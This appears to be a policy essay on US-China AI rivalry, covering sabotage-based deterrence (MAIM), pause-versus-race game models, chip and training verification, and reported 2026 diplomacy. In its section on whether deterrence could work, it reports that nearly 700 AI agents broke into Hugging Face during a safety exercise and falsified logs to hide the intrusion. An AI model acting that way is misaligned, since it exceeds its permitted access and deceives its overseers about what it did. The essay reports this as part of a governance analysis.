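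The best-known proposal for deterrence comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state would disable a rival's project before it achieved superintelligence, because the state may not survive if the rival loses control of the system, and the rival can dominate it if it keeps control. A rival that foresaw this would have little reason to try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

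An attacker could begin by quietly corrupting a training run, then move up to cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a crash programme like the Manhattan Project to reach superintelligence first would typically end in extreme escalation.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, because nuclear forces only have to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas sabotage has to stop the rival's AI project. The threat of sabotage won't deter a rival that expects to repair the damage quickly.

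### Could the threat work?

A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about. Satellites can find large data centres, but even the developer may not know what is happening inside one. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report. Foreign spies who could read the staff's messages might learn of a breakthrough sooner, but no government can count on that.

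The rival also has to know what would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents AI that develops better AI without human help as the main danger, but AI takes over research gradually. It took over much more of Anthropic's research during 2026, yet there was no obvious day on which to attack. A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer, but better software would let developers build more capable AI each year without exceeding it.

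Sabotage must then cause a long enough delay. Suppose an attack destroyed half of a country's AI chips but left the factories that supply them intact. If deliveries kept growing at the recent rate, which multiplies the stock by 3.3 each year, the country would have as many chips as before in about four months. That is less than China's average lag of seven months. The real delay could be much longer, because the country would also have to rebuild the data centres and their power supply. Ruining a training run sets the developer back by at most the few months the run has taken, unless the attacker can do it again. Attacking chip production would do the most damage, but it is mostly in Taiwan, so the attack would involve a third party and cut off much of the world's supply.

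Repeated attacks also raise the danger of war. If each act of sabotage had a 2% chance of starting a war, four acts a year for ten years would carry a total risk of about 55%. Sabotage might preserve the balance through a short transition, but it is a poor way to preserve it for decades.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better defences could make deterrence dangerously unstable, because if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. The paper also calls it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress for good rather than slow it. But it counts the slowdown as an advantage, because each side delays the other instead of speeding up its own work. It argues that deterrence matters most if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive strategic advantage seems imminent.

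Rendall and colleagues cite several other critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose reply is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for changes that would make the scheme meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that AI projects are already fairly easy to sabotage, so MAIM describes the existing situation, and states will face this threat whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also argued that the alternatives are worse. To limit escalation, the original paper recommends building data centres far from cities and telling rivals in advance which responses to expect.

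The first reply is partly right, because a government planning a secret crash programme must consider sabotage. But a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back. The threat deters only if the attacker can distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research, and leaves such research alone.

The EU would play little part in such a system. It has no cyber force of its own, although some member states have capable intelligence services, and its small share of compute gives the United States and China little reason to fear a European breakthrough. The Netherlands could slow both countries by stopping exports and servicing of ASML's machines. This would take much longer to work but carry less risk of war.

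### When is restraint each side's best reply?

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), begins by modeling the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation would give the two countries the highest economic growth, but each chooses sabotage. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to keep the peace, whereas in this game both countries sabotage each other.

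Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. One plausible reason is that an AI breakthrough could end the contest, leaving no later round for punishment. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

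A small example shows how a shared danger changes two equally capable states' choice between pausing and racing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance. If both race, they take less care and the chance of catastrophe rises to 25%.

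| One state's choice, and its rival's | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 3 | Payoff if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, rival pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pause, rival races | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.75 |
| Race, rival races | 0.13 | −0.38 | −0.88 |

If C is below 2.3, racing is better whatever the rival does. If C is between 2.3 and 3.75, the best reply is to do what the rival does, whether that is pausing or racing. If C is above 3.75, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

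Besides revising their estimate of C, governments can change the payoffs. If a safe loss were worth 0.5 instead of 0, for example because the winner shared the benefits, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.7 and 1.4. Detection can also discourage racing. Suppose C is 1, and a state that races alone gets only 0.3 if its rival catches it and disables its project. Racing against a pausing rival then becomes worse than pausing once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. Sabotage, sanctions or the loss of chip imports could impose that penalty.

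When C is 3, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 43% likely to pause too. If it has two rivals, and either could ruin the pause by racing, it would need to be about 65% confident that each will pause, assuming they decide independently. A pause is therefore harder to reach among three powers than between two, even if all three would prefer it.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a fuller model to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. They also assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. They vary the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

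The model produces four situations:

- **Safe harmony:** the cost of catastrophe is so high that both states pause.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Preemption:** both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier. So does moderate uncertainty, because neither state can be confident of winning by racing.

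In the model, preemption is most common when the two states are nearly equal, since a small cut in safety could then decide the winner. A more even balance might therefore make restraint harder. A clear American lead could also tempt China to race while the United States paused. Governments in the model avoid both problems if they fear a loss of control more, or expect to gain less from winning.

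Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Polls found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it was shown to be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a one-sided pause would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

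The model can't show whether real leaders have passed the threshold. Its 15% figure is a judgement based partly on a survey in which 38 to 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A president may not share voters' fears. The paper is an unreviewed preprint. One of its authors, Anthony Aguirre, helped run the worldbuilding contest, and his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for the ban. The model includes only two states, on the grounds that so much of the world's compute and talent is concentrated in them, so it leaves out the EU's interests.

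### How could rivals check an agreement?

Arms control requires enough access to catch cheating, but that access can reveal secrets, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains. This conflict is severe for AI because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate.

Counting chips reveals much less than examining the AI systems that run on them. Chips come from very few factories, and each one could be tracked in a register from the factory to a data centre. But existing counts are rough. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of smuggled chips in China is more than five times its lowest. A country could also stay within a limit on chips and still use them for something the agreement forbids.

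Inspectors in a data centre could compare its chips with the register and its electricity use with its declared activity. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training as well. Chips would record occasional snapshots of a model, and an inspector would later repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. The method could confirm that a declared run took place as described, but it wouldn't find a run on undeclared chips.

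A more ambitious plan would build some of the checking into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a small "guarantee processor" on each AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering. The processor could prove what the chip had done and limit what it would do in future. In principle, it could show that a training run stayed within the rules without revealing the model, which would ease the conflict that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

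Rivals would have to trust the processor. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and China would fear a similar weakness in an American chip. The device could use two processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and lock if their answers differ. The blocs could also put one protective casing inside another. Doubling the parts might raise the cost from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

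An international body could monitor chip production and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If it tested one in every thousand, it would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips and a 95% chance of detecting a batch of 3,000. A leading model needs far more chips than that, so sampling could expose a large secret programme. It would be almost useless against the theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough, as Aarne and Petrie note.

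They also suggest guarantees to preserve the balance of power. Chips could, for example, hold each bloc's largest training runs to an agreed ratio. Other guarantees would protect each country's sovereignty, perhaps by blocking the use of AI to attack another government. Such guarantees are among the few ideas that directly address the commitment problem, because a rising state could bind itself now in a way it couldn't easily undo later. But someone has to update the rules as AI changes, and whoever approves the updates gains a great deal of power. If Europe were one of the approvers, it would have more influence than its computing power alone gives it.

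| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and sales records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Smuggling | In use |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Can't show what the chips are doing | In use |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips a site has, and perhaps what it trained | Exposes secrets and misses hidden sites | Proposed; no treaty provides for it |
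| Company reports and audits | How developers test and use their models | Companies supply most of the evidence | Partly voluntary, partly required by law |
| Guarantee processors | What each chip did, or what it may do | Requires a design that all sides trust | Design only, though commercial chips have some of the parts |

Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, helped by rapid growth in compute. If every new chip had a guarantee processor and the stock of compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, 70% of it would be covered after one year and about 91% after two. If an agreement cut growth to 20% a year, covering half would take about four years. So governments would do better to introduce the hardware before they slow chip production.

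### What governments and companies agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In May they agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI, and officials held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that at the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

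In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round of talks for 27 November. The report does not confirm that the officials met.

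The presidents went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China.

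The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, because it could stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to handle this. He thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. The channel would not limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

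The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Trump's party lost control of Congress in November. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An agreement that depends on two leaders staying in power is unlikely to last through a long transition.

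Some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Senior figures at both companies also backed Chan and colleagues' call for mandatory reporting on the automation of AI research. In November Wang, who co-wrote the sabotage proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. He urged researchers to leave the "default path".

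These statements matter because governments would need the companies' help to check that an agreement was being followed. But a company that slows down alone loses customers, and competitors that agree to slow down together could break competition law unless a government approved the arrangement.

The companies have made more specific promises about safety than about speed. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the six is Chinese. A company could also meet all of these commitments while developing AI as fast as before.

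The EU is not part of the US–China dialogue. Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), and Russia, not the EU, joined the two countries in Shenzhen for a declaration on nuclear weapons. Trump also said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he does this, Europe will lose much of its planned computing capacity.

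Yet Europe already has some of what an agreement would require. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which is the kind of rule Triolo says the United States and China would need first. ASML installs and services the machines that print advanced chips, so it knows their locations, which a register of chip factories would need. Europe could offer both in return for a place in the talks.

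### Could an agreed slowdown last for decades?

Limiting chips might not slow AI enough. In the simple research model, the transition could take decades under a freeze on chips if the returns to research are weak, but software would keep improving quickly if they are strong. In that case, governments would also have to limit how much research AI does on itself. This limit would be much harder to check than one on chips, because the research can use the same chips as ordinary commercial work.

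A fixed limit would also weaken over time. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model halved every year. A model that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 100 after ten years, few enough to fit in an ordinary building. The parties would have to tighten the limit repeatedly, cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, or control the spread of research. Each would interfere more with ordinary business and science than the original agreement.

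The agreement would also have to survive politically. To have even odds of lasting 20 years, its risk of collapse could be no more than about 3.4% a year. The naval treaties between the world wars lasted 14 years, even though they limited ships, which everyone could count. After a collapse, AI could also advance faster than it would have without an agreement. If the world's stock of chips grew by 20% a year during a 15-year pause, it would be about 15 times as large at the end, and whoever broke the agreement first could immediately use its whole share. Limiting chip production would reduce this danger more than limiting chip use, but it would cost the economy more.

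Governments would also have to agree on where to freeze the balance. A freeze at existing levels would leave the United States with about seven times China's computing power, which Beijing would probably reject, while Washington would reject equality. They might settle on a ratio between equality and the current gap, with a share for Europe. Countries would then compete in using existing AI in factories, services and armed forces, where China has set ambitious targets. Relative power would change more slowly that way, so the others would have years to respond to one country's gains.

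An agreement to slow down for even a few years would give governments time to install verification hardware, protect their nuclear forces and learn whether they can control more capable systems. They could then renew it for a few more years, with tighter or looser limits depending on what they had learned. A short, renewable agreement would be easier to negotiate than one lasting a generation, but a government that thought it could win would have a chance to leave at each renewal.
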